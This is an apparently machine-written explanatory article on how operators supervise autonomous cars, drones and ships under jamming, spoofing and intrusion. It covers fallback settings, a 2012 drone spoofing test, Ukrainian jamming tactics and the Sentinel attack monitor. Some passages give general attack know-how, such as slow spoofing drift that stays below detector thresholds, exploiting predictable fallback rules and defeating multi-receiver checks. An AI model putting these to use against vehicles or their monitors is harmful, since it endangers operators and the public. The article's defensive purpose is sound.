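# Human oversight of autonomous vehicles under jamming, spoofing and attack

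## How people supervise autonomous vehicles, and how adversaries interfere

An autonomous vehicle is a car, aircraft, boat or ground robot that controls its own movement for at least part of a journey. Most have an operator, a person who sets goals, watches progress, settles questions the software cannot and, in some systems, takes the controls. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The operator may be aboard, in a van nearby or in an office on another continent.

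The operator's work changes in a contested setting, where someone is trying to disrupt, deceive, capture or damage the vehicle. A jammer can cut the operator off from the vehicle, and a false signal can make the vehicle appear in the wrong place on the map. The operator then has to judge from a distance what is happening, using information that may be wrong.

### One decision around the loop

A supervised vehicle depends on five basic parts. The onboard autonomy is the software that turns sensor readings into movement. The sensors include cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and inertial sensors (which track acceleration and rotation). The position source is usually a receiver for a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS. The communication link carries video and status to the operator and commands to the vehicle. The operator works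 at a control station with screens and controls. A remote operator knows the vehicle only through this equipment, so a fault or false data anywhere along the chain affects what the operator sees.

Suppose a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, comes up behind a lorry that blocks its lane. The sensors detect the lorry, but the software cannot determine whether it is parked or about to move, so it sends a request for help over the link. Most of the time the car then resolves the question on its own, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), which reports on the company's letter to a US senator. Otherwise a remote worker looks at the scene and answers, on average within seconds. The worker may propose a path round the lorry. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the software evaluates the proposal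 while still driving the car, and may stop the car if that is safest.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the link's median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A round trip to a worker abroad therefore takes about half a second in transit alone, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels seven metres. This delay hardly affects advice to a stationary car, but it matters a great deal when someone is trying to steer a moving one.

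### What the person decides, and how soon

In remote driving, a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle directly. In remote assistance, the person gives advice, such as a suggested path, while the vehicle keeps control of its movement. A standard from the engineering body SAE International makes the same distinction. As quoted in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021), it defines remote driving as "real-time performance" of some or all of the driving task, and assistance as information supplied when the automated system meets a situation it cannot manage. The standard sets no real-time requirement for assistance. A remote driver must always respond within fractions of a second, while an assistant can take several seconds as long as the vehicle can wait safely.

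*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American driverless-vehicle companies, found that remote staff generally advise and do not drive, but Tesla told the office that its staff can take over and drive at up to 10 miles an hour. Among the companies that gave figures, average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice.

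A person supervising several vehicles decides which one needs attention and what it should do next, and leaves the movement to the software. The time they have to respond depends on how long each vehicle can safely carry on or wait, and they must divide their attention among the vehicles. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. That ratio is possible because the workers respond to requests from the software instead of watching the cars.

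This arrangement works only if the software detects that something is wrong, a weakness that ordinary traffic seldom exposes. If the software calculates a false position with high confidence, nothing prompts it to send a request, and nobody is watching the vehicle. An operator who watches a few drones, however, might notice the error.

Three phrases describe how far a decision depends on a person. With a human *in the loop*, the vehicle waits until someone approves. With a human *on the loop*, the vehicle acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. With a human *out of the loop*, the vehicle acts and nobody can intervene in time. The phrases fit single decisions better than whole vehicles. For example, a military drone might fly its route with the operator on the loop but still need a person's permission to fire. An adversary can change the person's role by jamming the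 link, which puts an operator who was on the loop out of it, whatever the designers intended. Gaur (2026), in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, reports that some militaries are responding to interference by building drones that can navigate and select targets without a radio link.

### Interference, part by part

Jamming drowns out a radio signal so that the receiver cannot use it. When someone jams the link between operator and vehicle, the operator sees the video stutter, break into blocks or freeze. Status readings stop updating and commands go unacknowledged. The two directions can fail separately, so an operator may still see the vehicle but be unable to command it. A hill or an overloaded mobile network can cause the same symptoms. The vehicle then relies on its fallback behaviour, which is what it is set to do by itself when it loses the link,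 loses its position or has too little confidence. Several of the companies that answered Markey's office said that their cars typically pull over and stop. An adversary who can predict the fallback can exploit it, as has happened to drones in Ukraine.

Satellite navigation signals are easy to jam because they start out about as strong as a couple of light bulbs and weaken over more than 20,000 kilometres (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). A jammed receiver loses its position or reports it less and less accurately. This is a nuisance, but it doesn't mislead the operator, who sees a warning or a marker on the map that stops moving.

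Spoofing a satellite navigation receiver means sending it a false signal that it accepts as genuine, so that it keeps reporting a position but the wrong one. Crude spoofing is easy to spot. NBAA (2025), the American business-aviation association, quotes a pilot who has seen the reported location jump by 50 to several hundred miles, and cockpit messages may warn that GPS disagrees with the inertial system. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* also lists clock shifts as a sign. Ground-proximity systems fed a false position have issued pull-up warnings to pilots at a safe height. According to an extract from that US Federal Aviation Administration guide in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), the effects can start late and persist after the spoofing has ended, so the moment when the display goes wrong doesn't reliably show when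 or where the attack began. In a careful attack, the vehicle's marker moves along the planned route without jumping, and the only sign may be that the camera shows the wrong streets.

**Cameras and other sensors.** An adversary can blind a camera with bright light, alter a road sign so that software misreads it, or feed a lidar false echoes. A blinded camera gives the operator a washed-out picture. With false echoes or an altered sign, the video looks normal, but the car brakes for an obstacle that is not there or drives past a sign that any person could read. The operator has an advantage over the software because a trick designed for an image classifier often does not fool a human eye. The operator loses this advantage if the control station shows only the software's interpretation, with objects drawn as labelled boxes, without the raw video.

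Someone who breaks into the software of the vehicle or the control station may leave no visible sign. The intruder can change settings, make the vehicle carry out commands the operator never gave, or forge the status readings or the operator's guidance. In October 2011, news reports described a virus at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which American crews fly drones. It logged keystrokes, and a pilot would see no sign of this on the screen.

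The simplest ways to block an autonomous vehicle need no electronics. A person can stand in front of a delivery robot, park a van across the exit or throw a cloth over the sensors. Unless the cloth covers the cameras, the operator sees a live picture, a healthy link, a correct position and a vehicle that does not move. Intent is hard to judge, because for the first half-minute a pedestrian looking at a phone looks much like one who means to trap the vehicle.

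### How common interference with satellite navigation is

Most public figures on interference come from airlines. Hunt reports that the militaries and affiliated groups behind the interference are typically aiming at drones and missiles, and that passenger aircraft are collateral damage. The figures therefore show how much interference spills over to airliners, but little about how often it hits uncrewed vehicles.

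The spillover is large. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded 67% more reports of jamming and 193% more reports of GPS spoofing in 2025 than in 2023. Telangana Today reported IATA figures of 59 GPS loss events per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022. Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks interference, told Hunt that it affects around 900 flights a day. That is under 1% of the roughly 106,000 daily flights implied by IATA's count of 38.7 million for 2025, whereas 59 events per 1,000 flights would come to some 6,000 events a day. One flight can lose GPS several times, the IATA rate comes from a pool of flight data that may not represent the whole world, and a lost signal need not mean an attack, so the upward trend is more reliable than the estimates of how often interference occurs.

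GPS interference is falling in some places and rising in others. Latvia counted 26 cases in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, but bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026) gives 848 for January to October 2026, 27.7% fewer than in the same months a year earlier. In Finland the rate rose, with 1,704 reports in all of 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026. Gaur reports that the Middle East crisis of early 2026 brought the highest concentration of jamming on record at sea.

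GPS interference usually causes extra work and delay for airliners, because crews have other ways to navigate. Those are not always enough. An Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny on 25 December 2024 and failed twice to land in fog. Missiles from Russian air defences exploded near the aircraft, and it crashed in Kazakhstan, where at least 38 of the 67 people aboard died. Figuet believes the interference was not the primary cause, but that it kept the crew from landing where they should have.

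### Why an adversary is not just another fault

Engineers protect vehicles against faults by duplication. Suppose that a drone's link fails in one flight hour out of a thousand, and its satellite receiver equally often. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours, and a designer may reasonably accept that risk. But an adversary with two transmitters can cause both failures at any time, and will prefer to do so when the vehicle is landing or the operator is busy elsewhere. Years of safe operation therefore give a fair estimate of how often parts break, but almost no estimate of how the system will perform when someone attacks it at its most vulnerable moment.

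Unlike a broken antenna, an attacker can also adapt to what the operator tries. A jammer can follow the operator to a new frequency, and a spoofer whose sudden jumps set off alarms can switch to gradual changes. Slow changes are hard to catch because a detector has to tolerate ordinary error to avoid constant false alarms. In a hypothetical system, software compares the satellite position with an inertial estimate once a second, raises an alarm if they differ by more than ten metres, and otherwise resets the inertial estimate to the satellite position. A false drift of one metre a second never triggers the alarm, but after five minutes the vehicle is 300 metres from where it should be. An attack whose effects grow slowly enough to stay below the threshold of automatic detectors is known as a stealthy attack. Better detectors reduce the scope for such attacks but do not quite eliminate it.

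The person supervising the vehicle has to distinguish interference from a malfunction, and often cannot at first. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (Franklin, 2026), written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, notes that crews may be unsure whether the trouble is confined to their own aircraft, comes from a technical malfunction or affects the wider airspace. The cause can remain unknown even afterwards. Around fifty aircraft over the Netherlands had GPS trouble for some twenty minutes in November 2026, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Air traffic control thought jamming likely, and one analysis pointed to a possible source at sea, but nobody had established the cause when the article appeared. Investigators there could compare around fifty tracks, while the operator of a single drone has only one.

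### A demonstration and a disputed loss

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the clearest public evidence that a false signal can take over a drone. The University of Texas team ran the test at White Sands Missile Range in June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, an unmodified ten-pound drone typical of those police forces use. It carried an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors as well as GPS, and its software merged the readings into one estimate of position and speed. While the drone hovered about 60 feet up, the team sent false GPS signals from a hilltop about 620 metres away. The signals falsely indicated that the drone was rising, so the flight controller compensated and the drone dropped. A safety pilot stood by to keep it under control.

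Nothing on board had broken, and the flight controller responded correctly to the estimate it received. The designers had used only the altimeter to measure height, but the software still used vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, which introduced the error. A distant operator would have depended on much the same estimate, while people at the site could look up and see the aircraft.

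In the test, the team achieved only short-term control of the drone. Shepard and colleagues acknowledge that fine steering is difficult because the attacker needs to know the drone's true position continuously. Making it crash is much easier. Defences have improved. Since July 2025, the European Galileo system has offered digitally signed navigation messages, which allow a suitable receiver to recognise forged ones but do not protect against jamming.

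Six months before the test, in December 2011, the US Central Intelligence Agency lost an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone, and Iran showed a nearly intact one on television. An Iranian engineer claimed in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's links, which sent it into an autopilot mode that used GPS to fly home to Afghanistan, and had then supplied false coordinates so that it landed in Iran. US officials said they had no sign of hostile fire and that operators had lost control of the drone during a mission over western Afghanistan. A retired US air force general later blamed the landing on a problem with the aircraft.

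Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims highly questionable because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to fake. American engineers have added that the RQ-170 steers mainly by inertial navigation. Some experts have conjectured that Iran could have got around the encryption by jamming the military signal, if the drone had been programmed to fall back on the civilian one. No public evidence establishes whether it was. The airframe's good condition is not conclusive either, because a drone that lost contact with its operators and came down gently by itself could look much the same. In both accounts, the operators lost control first, and the drone's course then depended on settings chosen before take-off.

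## Deciding in advance what the vehicle does when contact fails

A fallback setting is an instruction the operator gives in advance because none will get through once contact fails. A digest of American drone law from the National Academies calls lost-link procedures "preprogrammed or predetermined". Whoever chooses the setting has to judge a situation that has not happened yet, and will not be able to see the vehicle when it does. If nobody chooses, the manufacturer's default applies.

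Someone also has to decide how long an interruption must last before it counts as lost contact. A vehicle that reacts to every half-second freeze will break off its journey whenever a hill briefly blocks the signal. If it waits ten seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres with nobody able to stop it. A drone that has lost only its link can still navigate home, but one that has also lost satellite navigation may be unable to do so, and a nearby jammer can block both. A drone therefore needs separate settings for losing its link, losing its position and losing both.

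### The choices and how they go wrong

The simplest choice is for the vehicle to carry on. Jammers have a limited range, so a survey drone that keeps to its route will often fly out of the jammed area. A robotaxi that does its own driving does not need the link to finish a trip. But nobody can correct the vehicle while contact is lost, and if someone is also spoofing its position, it may travel a long way in the wrong direction before contact returns. An armed drone raises the further question of whether permission to fire still holds once the link is lost.

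Holding means hovering, circling or, at sea, keeping station until the link comes back. This suits ordinary faults, many of which clear by themselves. How long a vehicle can hold depends on its type. A small drone with rotors uses battery power even to stay still, so it can hold only for minutes, whereas a boat can idle for hours if wind, current and other traffic allow.

If a hill or a gap in coverage has broken the link, it makes sense for the vehicle to go back to the last place with a good signal, because the link worked there a moment ago. But if the vehicle then resumes its route, it will probably lose contact again at the same spot. A car can seldom use this option, since it cannot reverse down a busy street.

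Returning to base gets the vehicle back but abandons the job. The vehicle needs enough fuel, a clear path and a reliable position fix, and a straight line home may run into a ridge or crane that the outward route avoided. Spoofing is a particular danger. In the disputed Iranian account of the RQ-170's loss, the drone was following a return setting that relied on GPS.

The remaining option is to stop the vehicle. A drone that lands at once is no longer a danger to other aircraft, but it may come down on a road, in water or in front of the people who jammed it. A boat that stops its engine drifts, and it can anchor only where the water is shallow enough. Stopping is the usual choice for a car, but it also causes problems.

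### How a Ukrainian unit keeps drones circling

A Ukrainian electronic warfare unit uses the go-back rule to trap Russian drones. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* quotes the officer in charge, who uses the call sign Secret. When his teams jam the drones, some carry on and others turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. Those that turn back head forward again once the jamming stops, so the unit can keep a drone circling in one place by switching the jamming on and off until the drone runs out of fuel.

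This is one officer's account of his own side's success, and he doesn't say how many drones were brought down this way. It is still plausible, because it requires only that the drone follow its programming. The rule works when a fixed obstacle such as a hill blocks the signal, but it fails against a jammer because the adversary controls the only condition that triggers it and the drone responds to each loss of signal as if it were the first.

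Any fixed rule has some of this weakness once the other side has worked it out. The advantage can also disappear quickly. Secret told the newspaper that his unit sometimes loses, overnight, the ability to bring down a type of drone after Russian engineers change its programming or hardware. Fallback settings for contested environments therefore need regular revision, even when the old ones have worked well.

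### A worked comparison of holding and returning

In an example with invented numbers, a drone loses its link and the operator wants only to get the aircraft back intact. Holding until the link returns succeeds 90% of the time, because that is how often ordinary faults clear before the battery runs low. Returning succeeds 70% of the time, and the other attempts fail because of wind, a weak battery or an obstacle. Holding is clearly better, and years of flight records would confirm it.

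If an attacker jamming the link knows that the drone will hold and keeps the jammer on, the success rate of holding falls towards zero. Returning still works about 70% of the time if the drone can navigate without the link. If a share *p* of all lost contacts are attacks of this kind, holding succeeds in 0.9 × (1 − *p*) of cases and returning in 0.7. Returning is therefore the better rule when *p* is above two ninths, or about 22%.

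A time limit does better than either. Suppose 60% of ordinary faults clear within two minutes, and the drone holds for two minutes, then goes home if the fault persists. It succeeds in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of ordinary faults.

| Rule | Ordinary fault | Jammer who knows the rule and persists |
|---|---|---|
| Hold until contact returns | 90% | near 0% |
| Return at once | 70% | about 70% |
| Hold for two minutes, then return | 88% | about 70% |

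The time limit makes results two percentage points worse in peacetime and is worth having once roughly 3% of lost contacts are attacks. It works only if the clock counts the total time without a link. If each brief recovery resets the clock, an adversary who lets the signal return now and then can hold the drone in place for as long as they could without the limit. Even a well-designed clock protects only the aircraft, because an adversary who wants to stop the mission can jam the link for two minutes and the drone will return home.

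An adversary may also learn the return route and wait along it. Suppose that this cuts a returning drone's chance of getting back to 10%, and that the adversary has enough people to keep jamming or to watch the route, but not both. A drone that always holds then almost never gets back, because the adversary can keep jamming, and one that always returns gets back 10% of the time, because the adversary can watch the route. A drone that holds at random 40% of the time and otherwise returns gets back 42% of the time, whichever the adversary chooses.

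Choosing at random creates a problem for civil aviation. When a drone's pilot loses contact, an air traffic controller has to keep other aircraft away from the drone and needs to know where it will go. One compromise is to make the random choice before take-off and tell the controller. This works only while the adversary cannot read the flight plan.

### When stopping is the danger

The standard fallback for a driverless car is what SAE International calls the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that the car enters when it cannot or should not continue the trip. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical sequence. When the system determines that it can no longer work safely within the conditions its designers intended, the car slows, pulls over if it can, stops and switches on its hazard lights. The reasoning is that a car that moves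 less has fewer ways to hit anything.

Tandon and colleagues object that this assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the travel lanes of narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the way. Cruise, which ran them, said at the time that a large event had overloaded the wireless network and delayed its contact with the cars. During a power cut in the city, other drivers had to swerve around stationary driverless cars. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a shooting that left three people dead and sent 14 to hospital.

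Staying put was the problem in North Beach, but pulling over can also do harm. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall notice, the car then wrongly tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her forward. Tandon and colleagues blame the sudden stop for making things worse, but staying put would have been safer than pulling over.

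These cases show that stopping can be dangerous, but not how often it is. The paper's table has eleven entries drawn from news reports, hearings and official filings, and a few of them concern cars that should have stopped and did not, including one that drove away from police. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. The evidence supports putting more effort into where cars stop, but not making cars stop less often, because none of these sources includes a count of the crashes that prompt stops prevented.

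None of the incidents was an attack, and the argument becomes stronger when someone is causing the stops. Anyone who can reliably trigger a car's fallback can influence where it stops, and a jammer that covers a junction may stop several cars there at once. Tandon and colleagues want cars that cooperate better with people, for example by recognising a police officer's gestures, following spoken instructions or accepting guidance from remote staff. But remote guidance needs a link, so when a car stops because it has lost that link, its onboard software has to find a harmless place by itself, or people at the scene have to direct or move the vehicle. Austin police have already had to move robotaxis that pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic.

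Since the car drives itself, it need not stop at once when it loses only its link to the operator. It could continue for a few minutes to a side street or a car park, staying on roads it handles well and avoiding any manoeuvre that would need the operator's advice. This is a reasonable default unless the car also detects that its sensors may be unreliable, in which case it should travel as short a distance as possible.

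### What the civil rules ask for

The most detailed official treatment of fallback is a safety code for autonomous cargo ships, adopted in 2026 by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency. The text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026) and exempts warships, so it does not cover the small uncrewed boats that navies use. It is voluntary. Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report* gives its effective date as 1 July 2026 and expects a mandatory version to be in force on 1 January 2032.

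Under the code, a ship that can no longer stay within its approved operating limits enters a fallback state that its designers defined beforehand. The designers must also define how the ship enters that state, stays there safely and recovers, and all of this must be testable. The fallback must not itself create an intolerable risk. Where the risk assessment calls for it, the ship should have more than one independent fallback available at any time, which helps when an adversary has made the first one useless. The crew and remote operators should receive an alert as the ship enters a fallback state, or if it needs to and cannot. The anchor should work automatically or by remote command in these states.

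Security incidents are treated separately from ordinary loss of contact because the link may be working perfectly, and the danger is that the ship will keep following commands sent over it. If someone compromises the remote operations centre, staff need a separate means of cutting off its communications and control. The ship then goes into fallback until it can reach a secure centre, unless another location, possibly the ship itself, can take over.

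The official position on drones is less settled. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that Part 108, the proposed American rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, would require operators to secure robust communications coverage, particularly for lost-link cases. The final rule is late. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported in early December 2026 that it had been under regulatory review since 10 July and was legally due on 7 December. It will probably resemble the proposal. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, the transport department's chief of staff says that what is public is "very much what's coming".

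International standards for the control link have just begun to apply. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, set 26 November 2026 as the date for its volume on link procedures and systems to take effect. Countries are writing the volume into their own rules, as the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji did in *SD-ATELCOM Vol VI* (2025). According to IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, ICAO's technical commission has recommended postponing the companion rules for operating remotely piloted aircraft across borders to November 2030. Unmanned Airspace reports that ICAO has described its work on link procedures and on fitting these aircraft into controlled airspace as unfinished. Operators may therefore have an international standard for the link some years before the international operating rules are settled.

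### Who may change the rule, and what lapses with the link

A fallback that suits the start of a mission may not suit the middle, because the wind may change, the control van may move, or a jammer may appear on the route home. Someone must be able to update the setting while the link still works, and the vehicle has to confirm what it received. Otherwise the operator may expect the drone at one landing place while it heads for another. Under a similar rule for voyage plans in the IMO code, the navigation system should confirm to the master that it has received the plan correctly, and should not use or alter a plan without the master's approval. Applying this rule to fallback settings would prevent a junior operator or the software from replacing them without approval.

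When the link fails, the operator's limits, such as "stay out of this area", should stay in force, because they are most useful when nobody is watching. Permission for a particular act should expire quickly, because it was based on the scene at that moment. If an operator approves a path round a parked lorry and the link then drops, a cyclist may have entered that path since. Any action that needs a person's consent each time has to wait until the link returns, or the designers have in effect removed the person from the decision.

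A ship's master remains responsible when contact fails. IMO's code requires every ship to have a human master in every mode of operation, and allows the master to work ashore if nobody is aboard. Under the code, the master should also have the means to intervene when necessary, which a master ashore does not have while the link is down. That leaves the master responsible for the choices made beforehand, including the fallback. This is a heavy burden for someone who may have taken over mid-voyage, and probably the best reason to include the fallback settings in the handover.

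### Taking control again

A signal that reaches the vehicle after contact fails may come from an attacker. For a time, Secret's unit sent Russian drones a false version of the command to reconnect to their operator. A drone that received it dropped its real controller, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. Reconnection therefore needs at least as much protection as ordinary flight. According to a document from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, ICAO's security requirements for the link include authentication, which establishes who sent a command; integrity, which shows that nobody altered it; and protection against replay, in which someone records a genuine command and sends it again later.

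Old commands are a hazard even without an attacker. An operator who has lost the picture may press "climb" several times, and if the network stores those commands and delivers them a minute later, the drone will obey instructions meant for its earlier position. A cautious design discards all commands sent while contact was lost. The vehicle then reports its position, its remaining fuel and what it did while out of contact, and the operator checks this before giving a new order. The IMO code likewise calls for a person to have enough time and information to understand the ship's situation before taking charge of it. It also rules out control from two places at once and calls for a clear display, ashore and on board, of who has control. After a security breach, the ship should not resume contact with the affected centre until someone has verified that the centre is secure.

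In the meantime the vehicle can stay in its fallback. The circling drones instead resumed their route as soon as the signal came back, so the jammers could turn them round repeatedly. Requiring a person to approve the resumption would break that cycle, but on a delivery round with twenty short dropouts an hour, the operator would do little except approve. A workable compromise is to let the vehicle resume by itself after the first brief loss or two, and require a person's approval once the losses repeat.

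How much control the operator gets back also depends on the design. Under the proposed Part 108, flight coordinators would give high-level commands through the automation rather than fly the drone directly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators objected that this effectively rules out traditional piloting. Their concern is strongest just after an outage, when a drone may be somewhere its automation handles badly. But a pilot who takes the controls over a link that has only just recovered may lose the link again halfway through a turn, whereas a drone told to "land at site B" can do so without further contact.

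## Noticing an attack: automatic warnings and human suspicion

A fallback setting helps only if something triggers it. Jamming triggers it by cutting the link, but a forged route or a spoofed position leaves the link working, so the vehicle carries on until a person or another piece of equipment detects the attack.

A detection aid is software or hardware that monitors the vehicle and warns the operator of a suspected attack. It continuously runs the same few checks and misses anything they don't cover. A person can notice almost anything odd, but tends to assume the cause is a breakdown rather than an attack.

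### A monitor that compares commands with behaviour

Engineers at the University of Virginia and the Georgia Tech Research Institute built a monitoring aid called Sentinel for the US Department of Defense. It is unrelated to the RQ-170 Sentinel, the drone that came down in Iran. Barry Horowitz, who led the work, explains the principle in *Cybersecurity for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Missions*, an article for AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists. Sentinel looks for behaviour that does not follow from the pilot's commands. If a waypoint on the route changes without a command from the pilot, or the camera turns the opposite way from the one the pilot ordered, an intruder is the likely cause.

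Sentinel is designed to detect intruders who are already inside the system, whereas ordinary security software tries to keep them out. It can therefore detect tampering by an insider, or by a supplier who planted malicious code in a component before delivery. However, engineers need to know the vehicle's design in detail and write a separate check for each function they want to monitor. They choose the most important functions, and Sentinel does not monitor the rest.

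*Security Engineering Project* (Horowitz, Beling and colleagues, 2015) describes the two halves of Sentinel's route check. The ground half logs what the operator types at the control station, and the airborne half monitors the autopilot for changes to the list of waypoints. When the list changes, the airborne half checks the ground log for a matching entry. If there is one, the display notes a normal change. If not, the display warns the operator of a possible attack and offers to restore the original route, fly the drone home or send it somewhere else.

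Sentinel compares the positions from three satellite receivers and raises an alert when the position being sent to the camera differs from the agreed one by more than 100 metres. A slow drift in one receiver eventually triggers the alert because the other two keep reporting the true position. A false radio signal is harder to detect because all three receivers may calculate the same wrong position from it. Horowitz and colleagues suggest using receivers for three different satellite systems, which would make spoofing harder. Their claim that nobody could then spoof all three at once is too strong, because a well-equipped spoofer could imitate more than one system.

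The camera checks rely on the stage of the mission. A command to retract the camera makes sense just after take-off or just before landing, but is suspicious over the target. The engineers accept that an operator may have a good reason for a strange command, so the design needs an override.

An intruder who controlled Sentinel could hide a real attack or invent one. The prototype therefore ran on computer boards from three manufacturers, with three operating systems and three versions of the monitoring software. It compared their outputs and could eliminate one that disagreed. Every few seconds, it also randomly chose which of the three was in charge. The monitoring functions took only 300 to 500 lines of code, few enough for engineers to check thoroughly. This arrangement protects against the corruption of one computer. It does not protect against false input to all three, such as a tampered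 log of the operator's typing, because their outputs would still agree.

### The flight tests, and a false warning

The team tested Sentinel on a Georgia Tech research drone at Blakely, Georgia, on 9 October 2014, according to the project's report, though Horowitz's article gives December. They launched three kinds of attack: a change of route, a growing error in the position data, and unwanted camera commands. For each, they flew with Sentinel off to confirm that the attack worked, and then with it on. Sentinel detected and halted all three. To keep the aircraft safe, the team corrupted only the position data sent to the camera, not the data used to steer the drone.

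The flights showed that the checks work in the air on real equipment. They give no useful estimate of how often Sentinel would miss an attack, because people on the same project designed both the attacks and the defences, and flew each combination only a few times.

The most instructive moment came by accident, in the last test. The team meant to hide the diversion by making the operator's display show the drone still on its planned route, but the disguise malfunctioned and froze the main display. The operator switched to a backup station on another radio frequency and ordered the drone back. Sentinel had no information about the backup station, so it found no matching entry in its log and warned of an attack.

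Horowitz and colleagues call this "a defining moment for the tests", because a hostile ground station would have looked the same to Sentinel. That is fair as a test of detection, but for the operator it was a false warning about a rescue. People mostly turn to backup equipment when something has already gone wrong, so such false warnings will tend to come at the worst time. If Sentinel had been set to reverse unexplained changes automatically, it would have sent the drone back onto the attacker's route.

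### What the pilots at Creech asked

The University of Virginia and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, also tried the idea with serving drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. In tabletop simulations, the pilots received warnings of attacks similar to those in Georgia, along with suggested remedies. These included resetting a waypoint and switching from GPS to inertial navigation, which is less accurate but harder to falsify from outside.

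The pilots found the detection useful but were unsure what to do next. One would have ended the mission even after the remedy had worked, in case other parts of the attack had yet to appear. This is technically sound because, as Kim, Horowitz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems*, an attack can spread from one subsystem to others coupled to it. A second pilot wanted to be able to call a cybersecurity expert during the flight. Slides from the Systems Engineering Research Center, SERC (2016), which sponsored the work, list another question the researchers had not expected, about aircraft that crews were preparing in the hangar for later missions. If one drone carries malicious code from a supplier, those aircraft may carry it too.

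A third pilot asked whether the monitor itself might be under attack. A forged warning can lead a pilot to abandon a mission, which gives the adversary the desired result without anyone touching the aircraft. The engineers' answer is the triple redundancy, but a pilot at the control station cannot see it unless the display reports it. There was also a precedent at Creech, where a virus found in 2011 logged keystrokes, as Sentinel's ground half does.

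The detailed report on these sessions is available only on request to the government. The public accounts give the pilots' remarks without numbers, so they don't show how many pilots would hesitate. The remarks are most useful as a list of questions that the designers of any aid will have to address.

### Suspicion is not the same as distrust

Psychologists studied people's trust in machines long before they studied how people using a machine come to suspect an attack. In *The construct of suspicion* (2014), Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield argue that suspicion is a separate state from trust, with three components that occur together: the person is uncertain, is working harder than usual to think of explanations, and believes that someone may intend harm.

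Suppose that a drone's reported position is 40 metres from where the operator expects it. The operator is suspicious in this sense only if they are trying to work out whether the wind or a spoofer is responsible. An operator who knows that the receiver is faulty distrusts it but is not suspicious, because they are not uncertain. One who wonders only whether the wind has picked up is uncertain but is not considering an enemy. One who can see a jammer on the next hill believes an enemy is responsible but has nothing left to work out.

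Suspicion is therefore temporary, and it is useful if it leads the operator to make a check that settles the matter. If it continues unresolved, it takes up time and attention while the vehicle keeps moving. Training may also make operators less likely to become suspicious, since the armed forces normally teach them to trust their systems.

### Thirty-two officers and an imperfect aid

Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, tested the theory on 32 US Air Force officers. The officers supervised a simulated ground vehicle through eight scenarios with help from a Sentinel. In some scenarios the Sentinel missed an attack, and in others it gave a warning when there was no attack. The researchers judged how desirable each decision was and recorded how long it took.

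False warnings did little harm; 95.3% of the responses in those scenarios were highly desirable. Responses to missed attacks were much worse. Of these, 17.2% were less desirable, and the researchers classed another 21.9% as over-reliance, in which the officer presumably took the lack of a warning to mean that all was well. The percentages are consistent with 64 responses of each kind, or two scenarios per officer, which would mean that 25 responses to missed attacks fell short, compared with 3 to false warnings.

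A warning alone did not make the officers more suspicious, but a warning together with a real attack did. In his doctoral thesis, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay suggests this is because a warning prompts operators to look more widely, and they become suspicious if they find something. After a false warning, the officers apparently looked, found nothing and carried on, which is what a designer would want. When an attack came with no warning, they still grew more suspicious and looked for more information, but their decisions varied widely.

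More suspicious officers also performed worse overall, but suspicion may not be the cause. An attack with no warning raises more suspicion and is harder to deal with, and that alone could produce the correlation.

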